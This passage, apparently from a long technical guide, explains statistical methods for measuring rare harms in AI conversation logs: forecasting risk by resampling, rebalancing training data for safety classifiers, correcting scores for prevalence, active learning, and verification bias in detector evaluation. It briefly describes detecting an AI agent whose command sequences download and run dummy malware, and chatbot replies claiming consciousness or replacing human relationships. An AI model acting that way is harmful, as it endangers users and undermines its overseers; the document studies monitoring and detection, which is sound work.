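Resampling can forecast harms before they happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of each prompt in a small test set, then used the ten riskiest to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. They converted each risk $p$ to $-\log(-\log p)$. On this scale, the highest risk tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they extended the line to the larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

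These forecasts depend on future prompts resembling the test prompts. Jones and colleagues also mostly measured risk as the probability of a specific harmful text, which can differ from the probability of any harmful answer. Counting logged events avoids both problems because it covers the requests people made and the answers they got. Resampling an answer can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that the logged user was harmed.

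Resampling is also harder for the systems that companies now run. Importance sampling requires access to the model's word probabilities, and steering requires its weights, which outside auditors rarely have. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that answer without a reasoning trace. In a longer conversation, a different answer would change what the user wrote next, so the analyst would have to simulate the user. An agent's run also depends on websites and files that may have changed since the original run.

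Resampling can still make an estimate of the overall rate more precise if the analyst draws the prompts at random from the log. The benefit depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 prompts from a log with an expected harm rate of 0.1% and learns the exact risk of each one. If every prompt has a 0.1% risk, the estimate is exact, while reading one answer per prompt would give a standard error as large as the rate. If 1% of prompts have a 10% risk and the rest have none, the standard error is about 31% of the rate. If one prompt in 1,000 always leads to harm and the rest never do, resampling adds nothing, and the analyst needs to sample more prompts to get a more precise estimate.

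Broadwater and Broadwater's results for Gemma fall between these extremes. About 5% of the prompts produced all the unsafe answers, and those prompts had an average risk of about 12%. Knowing each prompt's exact risk would reduce the number of prompts needed for a given precision by at most a factor of eight.

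## What experiments show about rebalancing training data

The sampling and correction methods described so far start with an existing detector, and most of them need fewer labels when it separates harmful from harmless conversations well. Developers train detectors on labelled conversations, but nearly every conversation in a raw log is labelled "harmless". Many developers therefore rebalance the data before training by changing the mix or weight of harmful and harmless examples.

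### Why a detector can call everything harmless

Training adjusts a detector to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its scores are on the training examples. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if conversation $i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the detector's score, read as a probability of harm.

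In the example log, 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. A detector that gives every conversation a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. If it learns only that harm is rare and gives every conversation a score of 0.001, the loss falls by almost 99%, to 0.0079. The example detector, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, could lower the loss to about 0.0041. Learning to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones therefore lowers the loss by only about half a percent of its starting value.

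Neural networks also learn from small batches of examples. About 97% of 32-conversation batches from this log contain no harmful conversation, so nearly every training step pushes the detector's scores down.

A detector that has learned to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones can also label everything harmless if its threshold is too high. Only 8.3% of the conversations that the example detector flags are harmful, so an accurate score for them is 0.083. Software that flags scores above 0.5 will flag none of them until the operator lowers the threshold. To tell whether a detector has failed to learn or only needs a lower threshold, the operator can check whether harmful test conversations score higher than harmless ones.

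Papers that report this failure don't always include that check. In *Next-Generation Cyberattack Detection with Large Language Models*, Chagna and Goldschmidt (2026) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to find attacks in computer system logs, and it labelled every sample as normal. They blame imbalanced training data, but they varied only the share of attacks in the test set. Their counts of yes-or-no predictions can't show whether RoBERTa had learned nothing or needed a lower threshold. Their results for a second model are hard to believe, since it caught none of 8,000 attacks in one test and 3,418 of 10,000 in another.

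*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes how rare classes affect decision trees, which classify examples through a series of tests. C4.5, a standard program for building these trees, removes tests that seem to add little. When every class but one is rare, it often removes all the tests and assigns every example to the common class. All examples then get the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

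### What each remedy does to the loss

Most remedies change how much the two kinds of examples contribute to the loss:

$$L_w = -\sum_i\left[w_1\,y_i\log p_i + w_0\,(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

With class weights, the developer sets $w_1$ and $w_0$ directly. In the example log, a $w_1$ of 999 and a $w_0$ of 1 make the harmful and harmless groups count equally. Oversampling gives the harmful group the same total weight by including each harmful conversation 999 times. The copies also spread harmful examples across the batches. With class weights, most batches contain no harmful examples, and one that does appear causes a very large adjustment to the detector. With both methods, the detector trains on the same 1,000 harmful conversations repeatedly, so it may memorise their wording.

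Undersampling keeps all 1,000 harmful conversations and a random 1,000 harmless ones. Training is fast, and on average undersampling affects the loss like setting $w_0$ to 1/999. But the detector isn't trained on the other 998,000 harmless conversations, which include most of the unusual ones that cause false alarms, such as violent fiction.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, adds new harmful examples instead of copies. It takes a harmful example $x$ and one of its closest harmful neighbours $x'$, and creates a point at a random position on the line between them:

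$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u\,(x'-x), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1$$

Interpolating between examples makes sense for measurements such as age and blood pressure. To do this with text, developers have to use embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text. A point halfway between the embeddings of two conversations may not correspond to anything a person would write.

Language models can write synthetic conversations in as many languages and styles as the developer requests, but the developer has to think of what to request. A prompt for conversations about self-harm would probably never produce the private code of shapes and colours that one Ash user invented. If a model writes only the harmful examples, the detector can learn to recognise the model's style instead of the harm, so developers need harmless synthetic examples too.

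Focal loss reduces the contribution of examples that the detector already classifies well. Lin, Goyal and colleagues introduced it in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) for finding objects in images. For one example it is

$$\text{FL} = -\alpha_t\,(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the detector gives to the correct label, $\alpha_t$ is a class weight, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to discount easy examples. When $\gamma$ is 0, this is ordinary weighted cross-entropy.

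Suppose a detector partway through training scores all 999,000 harmless conversations at 0.01 and all 1,000 harmful ones at 0.1. With cross-entropy, the harmless conversations contribute about 10,040 to the total loss and the harmful ones 2,303, even though the detector has the harmless ones nearly right. With focal loss, using a $\gamma$ of 2 and equal class weights, the harmless conversations contribute about 1 and the harmful ones 1,865. But focal loss also magnifies the effect of labelling mistakes. If reviewers have labelled a harmful conversation as harmless and the detector scores it at 0.9, it keeps 81% of its cross-entropy loss, while the easy harmless ones keep 0.01%.

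*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't rebalance the original data. A language model reads hospital notes and predicts whether the patient will have a cardiac arrest. A simple classifier then predicts whether the language model is right, and the program reverses the answers classified as wrong. Bulgakov and Turchin, whose method is patent-pending, say that right and wrong answers are typically split almost evenly, so the classifier has balanced data. But that requires a language model that is wrong about half the time. If a judge of AI logs were right 99% of the time, the classifier's data would again be imbalanced, with 99 right answers for every wrong one.

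### Correcting scores for the true prevalence

Rebalancing raises a detector's scores because it makes harm look more common than it is. The correction comes from Bayes' rule. Let $b$ be the harmful share of the training data and $p$ the score of a conversation $x$. If the scores are accurate for the training data, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(x\mid\text{harmful})}{P(x\mid\text{harmless})}\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

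The first ratio on the right describes how much more typical the conversation is of harmful ones than of harmless ones. Random rebalancing changes $b$ but leaves this ratio alone. The same equation therefore holds in the log, with the true prevalence $\theta$ in place of $b$ and the corrected probability $p'$ in place of $p$. Dividing one equation by the other removes the unknown ratio:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-b}{b}\times\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

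If a detector trained on data that is half harmful gives a conversation a score of 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1. The middle factor is 1 because half the training data is harmful. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the last factor is 1/999. The corrected odds are therefore 9/999, or about 0.009, so the conversation has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful.

| Score after training on half-harmful data | Chance of harm at a prevalence of 0.1% | Chance of harm at a prevalence of one in a million |
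|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.0009% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.9999 | 91% | 1% |

Elkan proves an equivalent formula and points out that it relaxes a basic assumption of machine learning, that training and test data come from the same population. The formula still requires the harmful training examples to resemble the harmful conversations in the log, and the harmless examples to resemble the harmless conversations. Harmful examples collected for training often differ from those in the log.

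For logistic regression, the correction changes only one number. Logistic regression adds up weighted features of an example, plus a constant, to get the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor therefore shifts only the constant. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, call this prior correction and subtract

$$\ln\left[\left(\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)\left(\frac{b}{1-b}\right)\right]$$

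from the constant. For half-harmful training data and a prevalence of 0.1%, this is $\ln 999$, or about 6.9.

King and Zeng, who wanted to predict wars between countries, also describe how to apply the correction during training instead, by giving each positive a weight of $\theta/b$ and each negative a weight of $(1-\theta)/(1-b)$. In the example, a harmful conversation gets a weight of 0.002 and a harmless one 1.998, so the weights undo the rebalancing, just as inverse-probability weighting undoes oversampling in a survey. Weighting is slightly less precise than prior correction if the form of the model is right, but more robust if it is wrong. King and Zeng usually prefer weighting when the true prevalence is known.

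The same formula works after oversampling or class weights, with $b$ as the effective harmful share. It doesn't work after focal loss, which distorts scores in a different way. With a $\gamma$ of 2 and equal class weights, a perfectly fitted detector would score a group of conversations of which 0.1% are harmful at about 0.07, even with the mix of examples unchanged.

An analyst who doesn't know the prevalence can estimate it from the classifier's scores without retraining. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) describes a procedure that starts with a guess at the prevalence and uses it to correct every score in the new data. The average of the corrected scores becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops changing. In an earlier conference paper, Latinne and colleagues (2001) used the method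 to label maps from remote sensing data and raised the classification rate by 5.8%.

That task had several classes, and its results don't show that the method works for harms as rare as one in a thousand. For a detector that outputs only "flag" or "no flag", the procedure ends at the same estimate as the Rogan-Gladen correction, except that the estimate can't go below zero. The procedure is therefore just as sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate.

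### When moving the threshold does the same job

The correction multiplies every conversation's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change how the conversations rank. A threshold on the original scores therefore flags the same conversations as the matching threshold on the corrected scores.

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a missed case costs $C_{FN}$, an operator should flag a conversation when its probability of harm exceeds

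$$p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

as the textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* explains. If missing a harmful conversation is as bad as 99 false alarms, the threshold is 1%.

Elkan shows how to get the same decisions by rebalancing. To make a classifier with threshold $p_0$ behave as though its threshold were $p^*$, the developer multiplies the number of harmless examples by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\times\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

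With the usual $p_0$ of 0.5 and a $p^*$ of 1%, the factor is 1/99. In the example, the developer could train on about 10,100 of the 999,000 harmless conversations and flag scores above 0.5, or train on all of them and flag scores above 0.01. The developer has to choose the harmless examples at random, because discarding only the easiest ones would change their distribution and the formula would no longer apply.

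Elkan recommends training on the original data and moving the threshold. This also lets the operator change the threshold later, when the review team grows or shrinks, without training a new detector. The formula for $p^*$ needs accurate probabilities, but if a detector ranks outputs well without giving accurate probabilities, the operator can still choose a threshold by testing different values on labelled data.

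The two approaches are equivalent only if the detector learns the same ranking from both sets of data. Elkan argues that this is roughly true of Bayesian classifiers, which model each class separately, and of decision trees before pruning. It is not true of C4.5's pruning. It may also not be true of a neural network whose batches rarely include a harmful example. The same may apply to a model too simple to fit all the data, because the weights on the examples then determine which ones it fits best.

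### What rebalancing does to calibration and ranking

Medical researchers have tested rebalancing more carefully than developers of AI detectors, because doctors use risk scores as probabilities. *The Harm of Class Imbalance Corrections for Risk Prediction Models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) compared uncorrected models with models trained after undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, using two kinds of logistic regression in simulations and on data for diagnosing ovarian cancer.

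All three methods produced models that strongly overestimated the risk, and none increased the area under the ROC curve. Rebalancing improved the trade-off between catching cases and avoiding false alarms, but moving the classification threshold gave similar results.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the test to several other machine-learning methods in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*. In every simulated scenario, the models without an imbalance correction were at least as well calibrated as those with one. Recalibrating the scores afterwards did not always fix the miscalibration. This suggests that rebalancing can change a complex model's odds by different factors for different examples, in which case the formula for prior correction would not fully undo the change.

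The errors would be large in a log with little harm. If the example detector's scores were accurate for data that was half harmful conversations, even unflagged conversations would score about 0.09. Adding up the scores over the log would put the harmful share at 10%, a hundred times its true value.

These results apply fairly directly to probes, the detectors that read a model's internal activity, because many probes are logistic regressions. The results are weaker evidence about fine-tuned language models, which have far more parameters and learn in batches.

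### Six strategies on five safety classifiers

Mishra and colleagues compared six strategies for training language-model classifiers on imbalanced data: standard cross-entropy, class weights, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. They used each strategy to fine-tune five classifiers on 29,710 prompt-reply pairs, about 3.7% of which contained a harmful reply.

Oversampling and undersampling both raised the share of harmful pairs to 20%. Given the original share in the training set, oversampling would include each harmful pair about 6.5 times, and undersampling would discard about 85% of the harmless pairs. For each classifier, the researchers kept the strategy with the highest recall on 5,236 validation pairs. If strategies were within two percentage points of each other, they used F1 to decide.

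The table shows each classifier's winning strategy and its results on the test set. The areas are under the precision-recall curve.

| Classifier | Winning strategy | Area before fine-tuning | Area after fine-tuning | Recall after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | Standard cross-entropy | 0.076 | 0.683 | 75.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.357 | 0.646 | 75.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Class weights | 0.252 | 0.885 | 87.6% |
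| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.615 | 0.685 | 75.9% |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.099 | 0.706 | 71.5% |

The improvements come from fine-tuning and the winning strategy together. Mishra and colleagues don't publish scores for the losing strategies, so the table doesn't show the margin of any win, or whether Llama Guard would have done nearly as well with standard cross-entropy.

Some of the wins may be due to chance. If harm was as common in the validation pairs as in the rest of the training data, the validation pairs included about 190 harmful replies. A difference of two percentage points in recall would then be about four replies, which is less than the standard error of about three points at 75% recall.

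Choosing the strategy by recall could also favour rebalancing, because rebalancing raises scores and so increases recall at a fixed threshold, even if the classifier ranks replies no better. The researchers later tuned each classifier's threshold for F1 but don't say which threshold they used when choosing the strategy.

Despite this, DeBERTa did best with no rebalancing and had the second-highest F1 of the five, 0.695. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that plain fine-tuning does not work well with such imbalanced data. The experiment gives a developer good reason to fine-tune on the right labels, but little help in choosing between the six strategies. A better test would use the best threshold for each strategy and repeat the training several times, with all the results published.

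### When there are very few harmful examples

Having few harmful examples is often a bigger problem than having a low share of them. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Paul Allison (2012) points out that 20 events in a sample of 1,000 are a problem, while 2,000 events in a sample of 100,000 are plenty, even though both shares are 2%.

King and Zeng give a formula that supports this. Logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in small samples, and in a simple case with one feature, the bias in the constant is roughly

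$$\frac{\bar\pi-0.5}{n\,\bar\pi(1-\bar\pi)}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\bar\pi$ is the average probability of an event. When events are rare, this is close to −0.5 divided by the number of events. With ten harmful examples, the estimated probabilities would be about 5% too low in relative terms, and with 100 they would be about 0.5% too low, however many harmless examples there are.

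King and Zeng offer a correction for this bias, separate from prior correction. The lecture notes *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* report that King and Zeng's method overcorrects somewhat in samples of fewer than about 200. The notes recommend penalised maximum likelihood, which also works when a feature separates the two classes perfectly. In King and Zeng's own experiments, a penalised method and their correction almost always gave answers within half a percent of each other.

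Neither oversampling nor class weights can fix a shortage of positives. Copying ten harmful conversations 1,000 times each still gives the detector only ten distinct examples of harm. Developers with very few positives can still have good reasons to rebalance.

One reason to use fewer negatives is cost. King and Zeng show that positives carry more information than negatives when events are rare, and advise collecting every positive but seldom more than two to five times as many negatives. In their data on wars, only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were positive, and they estimate that researchers adding new variables to such data could save about 99% of the nonfixed collection costs. Comparing a feature's average in the two groups shows why. If the feature varies equally in both, the variance of the difference between the averages is proportional to $1/n_1 + 1/n_0$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are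 the numbers of positives and negatives. With 1,000 positives, using 5,000 negatives gives five sixths of the precision of using an unlimited number.

That advice is for estimating how features relate to an event, but a detector for a large log needs more harmless examples. At a false positive rate of 0.09%, where half of the example detector's flags would be right, 5,000 harmless conversations would produce only four or five false alarms. That is too few to set the threshold accurately or to train the detector on what causes them.

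Rebalancing can also help when training fails without it, as with C4.5. This is plausible for neural networks too, but the experiments by Mishra and colleagues neither confirm nor refute it. A developer can train one detector on the original mix and another on a rebalanced one, then compare their recall at the same review budget on data with the original mix. If the rebalanced detector finds no more harmful conversations, rebalancing has only made the scores harder to interpret.

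### Training on imbalanced data without labels

All these remedies need labels, since a developer can't copy the harmful examples without knowing which ones they are. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied how imbalance affects methods that learn without labels. These methods are meant to find what a language model already represents as true or false, for tasks that people can't label reliably.

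One method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), shows the model each claim twice, once followed by a word such as "true" and once by its opposite. It records the model's internal activity each time and looks for a direction in which the two versions get confident and opposite scores. Another method uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the differences between the two versions vary most.

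The researchers tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Every problem had one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%, then measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a test set.

CCS and PCA did at least as well when trained only on incorrect solutions as when trained on a balanced set, but they did significantly worse when trained only on correct solutions.

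The good result from training on only incorrect solutions surprised the researchers. Before training, both methods subtract the average activity for the "true" versions from each "true" version, and do the same for the "false" versions, to remove the effect of the added word. If every solution is incorrect, every "true" version is a false statement, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between truth and falsehood. The same reasoning applies when every solution is correct, and performance did fall in that case. The experiment shows that it matters which class dominates, but not why. A log of mostly acceptable AI outputs is more like the training set of correct solutions, on which these methods did worse.

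A second test, closer to log monitoring, used sequences of ten computer commands from an AI agent that was either doing its task or trying to download and run a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an area under the ROC curve above 0.75.

A probe trained on labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, had an area of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The mix of commands couldn't affect this probe because it wasn't trained on them. But with the 8-billion-parameter version, its area was only 0.67, lower than the 0.75 CCS could reach with balanced data, so it isn't a reliable replacement.

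In the command data, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones. A method could therefore score well partly by recognising the weaker model's style, which would make detection look easier than it is. The researchers also used labels to decide which end of each unsupervised direction meant "true", which someone without labels couldn't do.

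Canavan and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a developer could get rough labels by asking a language model about each example, then use those labels to rebalance the training set. They warn that without correct labels to test on, a method could fail without anyone noticing.

### Active learning

Rebalancing reuses the harmful examples a developer already has, while active learning finds more. In active learning, the developer trains a detector on a small labelled set, runs it on the log and uses its scores to choose which conversations people should label next. The developer then adds the new labels to the training set and repeats the process.

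With the example detector, collecting 200 harmful conversations would take about 2,400 labels instead of 200,000.

OpenAI used this approach in an early moderation system that detected sexual and hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) list an active learning pipeline for capturing rare events among the steps the system's success relied on, along with clear labelling instructions and data quality control. They say that these steps together can produce classifiers that outperform off-the-shelf models, but that comparison doesn't measure how much active learning contributed.

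A common rule in active learning is to label the examples the detector is least certain about, usually those with scores near 0.5. This rule can work badly after rebalancing. If the detector was trained on half-harmful data, a conversation with a score of 0.5 has a 0.1% chance of being harmful in the example log, the same as a randomly chosen one. Its label may still help the detector avoid a false alarm, but labeling only such conversations finds harmful ones no faster than random sampling. To find them faster, the developer has to choose conversations with much higher scores.

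Labeling high-scoring conversations mostly finds harm that resembles what the detector has already learned to recognize. The Ash user's private code would get a low score in every round, so no one would label it and the detector would never learn to recognize it. Developers can reserve some labels for randomly chosen conversations, although at this prevalence 1,000 such conversations will contain only about one harmful case. User reports and searches by people trying to fool the detector can supply other kinds of harmful examples.

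Some later systems generate much of their training data instead of collecting it. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers at Anthropic wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content and had language models produce training examples from them. Developers can use this method before a harm has appeared in any log, and they can choose the mix of harmful and harmless examples. But that mix doesn't reflect how common the harm is in real logs, so the classifier's scores need correcting before anyone uses them to estimate prevalence.

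Developers can also use labels from active learning to estimate prevalence if they give every conversation some probability of selection and record that probability, as Pinterest does for its daily sample. Without those records, they can still use the labels to train a detector but not to make an unbiased estimate of prevalence.

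## How biased training and test sets mislead

Changing the ratio of harmful to harmless examples shifts a detector's scores, but a formula can often undo the shift. No such formula exists when the harmful examples in a dataset differ in kind from those in the log, or when nobody looked for the cases a detector missed. These faults in how examples are collected are easy to overlook because developers often collect the test set the same way as the training set, so both have the same gaps.

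### When reviewers check only flagged conversations

In the example log of a million conversations, the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones. If reviewers read only flagged conversations, they never see the 100 harmful ones that the detector missed, so its recall appears to be 100% instead of 90%. They also never see the harmless conversations that it didn't flag, so its false positive rate appears to be 100% instead of 1%.

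Adding 1,000 random unflagged conversations hardly changes the measured recall if the analyst pools everything without weights. If one of the 1,000 is a missed case, the unweighted recall is still 900/901, or 99.9%, while the weighted estimate would be 48%.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, measured the effect of leaving out sampling weights. In their simulations, algorithms searched medical records for a disease, and doctors checked every flagged patient and a random sample of the rest. Across 162 scenarios, leaving the weights out overstated recall by an average of 12.9 percentage points and the false positive rate by an average of 38.1 points. With the weights, the average error in recall was about half a point.

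The weights remove the bias, but estimates from a small sample are still imprecise. In a real group of 2,503 breast cancer patients, an algorithm caught 63% of the recurrences within three years. When Tang and colleagues drew repeated samples of 125 unflagged patients, 95% of their estimates of this recall fell between about 45% and 87%.

### The Begg-Greenes correction

Often there is no sampling plan, and reviewers have simply checked some cases and not others. Colin Begg, a statistician, and Robert Greenes, a physician, proposed a correction for this situation in medicine, which Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain with a worked example. Let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged units, and $h_1$ and $h_0$ the harmful shares among the units in each group that people checked. Then

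$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_1h_1}{n_1h_1+n_0h_0}$$

In one example, 2,688 patients received a heart scan, but only 471 of them also had the invasive test that shows whether a patient has coronary artery disease.

| Scan result | Patients | Checked | Diseased among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

Among the checked patients, the scan caught 195 of 200 cases, or 97.5%. Scaling each row up to all its patients gives about 650 cases caught and 144 missed, for a recall of 81.9%. The 95% interval is wide, from 68% to 93%, mainly because the estimate of missed cases depends on five patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, concludes that corrections like this one fail when there are few false negatives, as is usual with rare harms.

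The correction also requires that, among units with the same detector result, the checked ones are as likely to be harmful as the unchecked ones. Statisticians call this condition missing at random. If checking also depends on something in the records, such as the user's language, the analyst can apply the correction separately for each language. If several detectors send cases to reviewers, the analyst can group units by their combination of results, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does for three screening tests.

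Random sampling guarantees the condition, but selecting conversations by user complaints usually violates it. Suppose reviewers read unflagged conversations only after a complaint, and harmful ones are ten times as likely as harmless ones to cause a complaint. The correction would then estimate about 1,000 missed cases instead of 100, which lowers the estimated recall to 47%. If harmful conversations were instead a tenth as likely to cause a complaint, because users had asked for the harmful content, the estimated recall would be 99%. Arifin and Yusof describe an extension for this case, in which the analyst tries a range of plausible ratios of complaint rates and reports the highest and lowest recall.

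A different bias arises when flagged and unflagged units get different kinds of checks. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* calls this differential verification and notes that it can bias results in either direction. Suppose clinicians read the flagged conversations in the example, while a judge with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% labels the unflagged ones. The judge would report about 1,080 missed cases, of which only 90 would be real, and the detector's recall would appear to be 45%.

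### Cases found through keywords or complaints

Researchers studying abusive posts on social media encountered these problems years ago. At most about 3% of tweets are abusive, so dataset builders searched for words and topics likely to attract abuse. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined six well-known datasets and found that none was a purely random sample.

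One of the most widely used datasets for detecting abusive language contained 16,165 tweets, many of them about whether women should be football commentators. Sexist remarks were so common in those tweets that "commentator" and "football" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labeled 70% of them abusive, although at most 5% were.

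A test on the same dataset would not have revealed the problem, because football was a good sign of abuse there too. The classifier had an F1 of 80.5 (out of 100) on its own dataset but between 53.0 and 61.7 on the other five. Classifiers did much better across two datasets that started from random samples, scoring 84.7 and 85.8 when trained on one and tested on the other. The datasets also came from different sites and defined abuse differently, so the sampling method may not explain the whole gap. The football test is better evidence because it isolates the effect of topic.

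*Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (2020) reviewed 63 abusive language datasets and judged nearly all to be radically unrepresentative. According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), searching for posts by keyword also lowers the share of offensive posts that are abusive rather than merely rude.

A company that searches its logs for "suicide" will find users who write the word, including students writing essays about it, but will miss the Ash user who wrote in a private code. User complaints also miss some harmful conversations. Suppose 300 of 1,000 harmful conversations led to complaints, and a detector catches 95% of those but only 40% of the rest. Testing it on the complaints alone would give a recall of 95%, but its recall across all 1,000 is 56.5%.

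### Synthetic cases and a test on outside conversations

Developers who write or generate harmful examples also decide what harm looks like in the test. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft trained detectors on synthetic data and then ran them on real conversations. They argue that a log can't show psychological harm directly, because the harm depends on the user and may build up over many conversations. So they look for eight risky behaviours in a chatbot's replies, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships.

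A program turned the definition of each behaviour into test prompts and scenarios and ran them on several language models. A judge then labelled the 47,062 replies. The researchers trained a linear classifier on embeddings of the replies. They also built a cascade, in which the classifier screens replies at a low threshold and the judge must confirm each flag. One person labelled 644 of the replies, and the researchers used this labelled set to choose thresholds and run the final test. The table compares precision on that test with precision on two sets of real conversations.

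| Test data | Linear classifier | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out synthetic replies | 76% | 86% |
| Conversations involving delusions | 66% | 97% |
| Excerpts from the companion chatbot Replika | 38% | 76% |

Lower prevalence could explain the fall in precision from 76% to 38%, even if the synthetic cases were not too easy. The odds that a flag was right fell by a factor of about five. This would happen if the risky behaviours were about five times rarer in the Replika excerpts than in the synthetic test set and the classifier's error rates stayed the same. Such a difference is plausible because the researchers chose the synthetic test replies to include many positives. The Replika figures have wide margins of error because they come from 100 reviewed flags.

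Recall would help settle the question, but it is unknown for the real conversations because people reviewed only flagged replies. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about recall or prevalence in those conversations.

The researchers found one clear difference between the two kinds of data. The judge flagged 26.7% of the Replika replies as claims to have a physical body, far more than the trained classifiers did. Of the flagged replies, 77% contained actions written between asterisks, as in role-play, compared with 25% of the replies it did not flag. The researchers had left role-play out of the training data, so the classifiers may have missed real cases. It is equally possible that the judge took fiction literally, and more human labels are needed to tell which happened.

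In a random sample of English conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the cascade flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the cascade should flag only replies that the judge also flags.

Akpinar and colleagues warn that calibration may not transfer to live traffic. They used the human-labelled synthetic replies to convert each classifier's scores to probabilities, and set the cascade's first threshold to keep at least 90% of the positives in those replies. If real positives get lower scores than the synthetic ones, the first stage will discard more of them before they reach the judge.

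A company can plant known harmful conversations in its log and count how many the detector finds, but the result applies to real harmful conversations only if the planted ones are equally hard to recognise.

### Labels from an earlier detector or judge

Companies often use the output of one detector to train the next. Suppose the operator in the example labels the 900 confirmed conversations as harmful and the rest of the log as harmless. This mislabels the 100 harmful conversations that the old detector missed, so the new detector learns to miss the same kinds of harm.

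Testing on the same labels rewards this mistake. A perfect new detector would flag all 1,000 harmful conversations, but the 100 that the old detector missed would count as false alarms, so its measured precision would be 90%. A detector that flagged only the other 900 would score 100%.

Some dataset builders add unflagged material to limit the problem. *Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020* (2021) describes a hate-speech competition whose organisers collected tweets that a weak classifier had flagged and added a random 5% of the unflagged ones. An analyst can count each added tweet as 20, since 1 in 20 was sampled, to estimate what the classifier missed. Without this weighting, the data mostly represent the kinds of hate speech that the classifier already recognised.

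If the same judge labels both the training set and the test set, the evaluation is similarly circular, because it measures how well the new detector imitates the judge. The training, validation and test sets of Mishra and colleagues add up to the 41,944 replies that their judge labelled, so the 87.6% recall of their best classifier mainly measures agreement with the judge. Akpinar and colleagues avoided this problem by using human labels for the final test, though one person provided all the labels.

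### Repeat users, duplicates and recognisable sources

A detector can do well on a test because the test examples closely resemble its training examples. In the football dataset, one author wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two authors wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier could score well by learning how those three people write.

Splitting a log at random often puts conversations from the same user in both the training and test sets. If 20 users wrote 50 harmful conversations each, and a developer put a random fifth of the conversations in the test set, nearly every one of those users would appear in both sets. Neighbouring replies are also alike. In the delusion-related conversations, Akpinar and colleagues found that after the cascade detected a behaviour, it was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to detect the same behaviour in the next reply.

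Developers need to keep related material together when they split data into training and test sets. Akpinar and colleagues assigned all replies from the same test case to one side of the split. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail for live traffic whose developers kept the examples they used to generate training data out of the test sets. They also added harmless cases to the test sets where real traffic supplied too few, so the guardrail's F1 on those sets may differ from its F1 in use.

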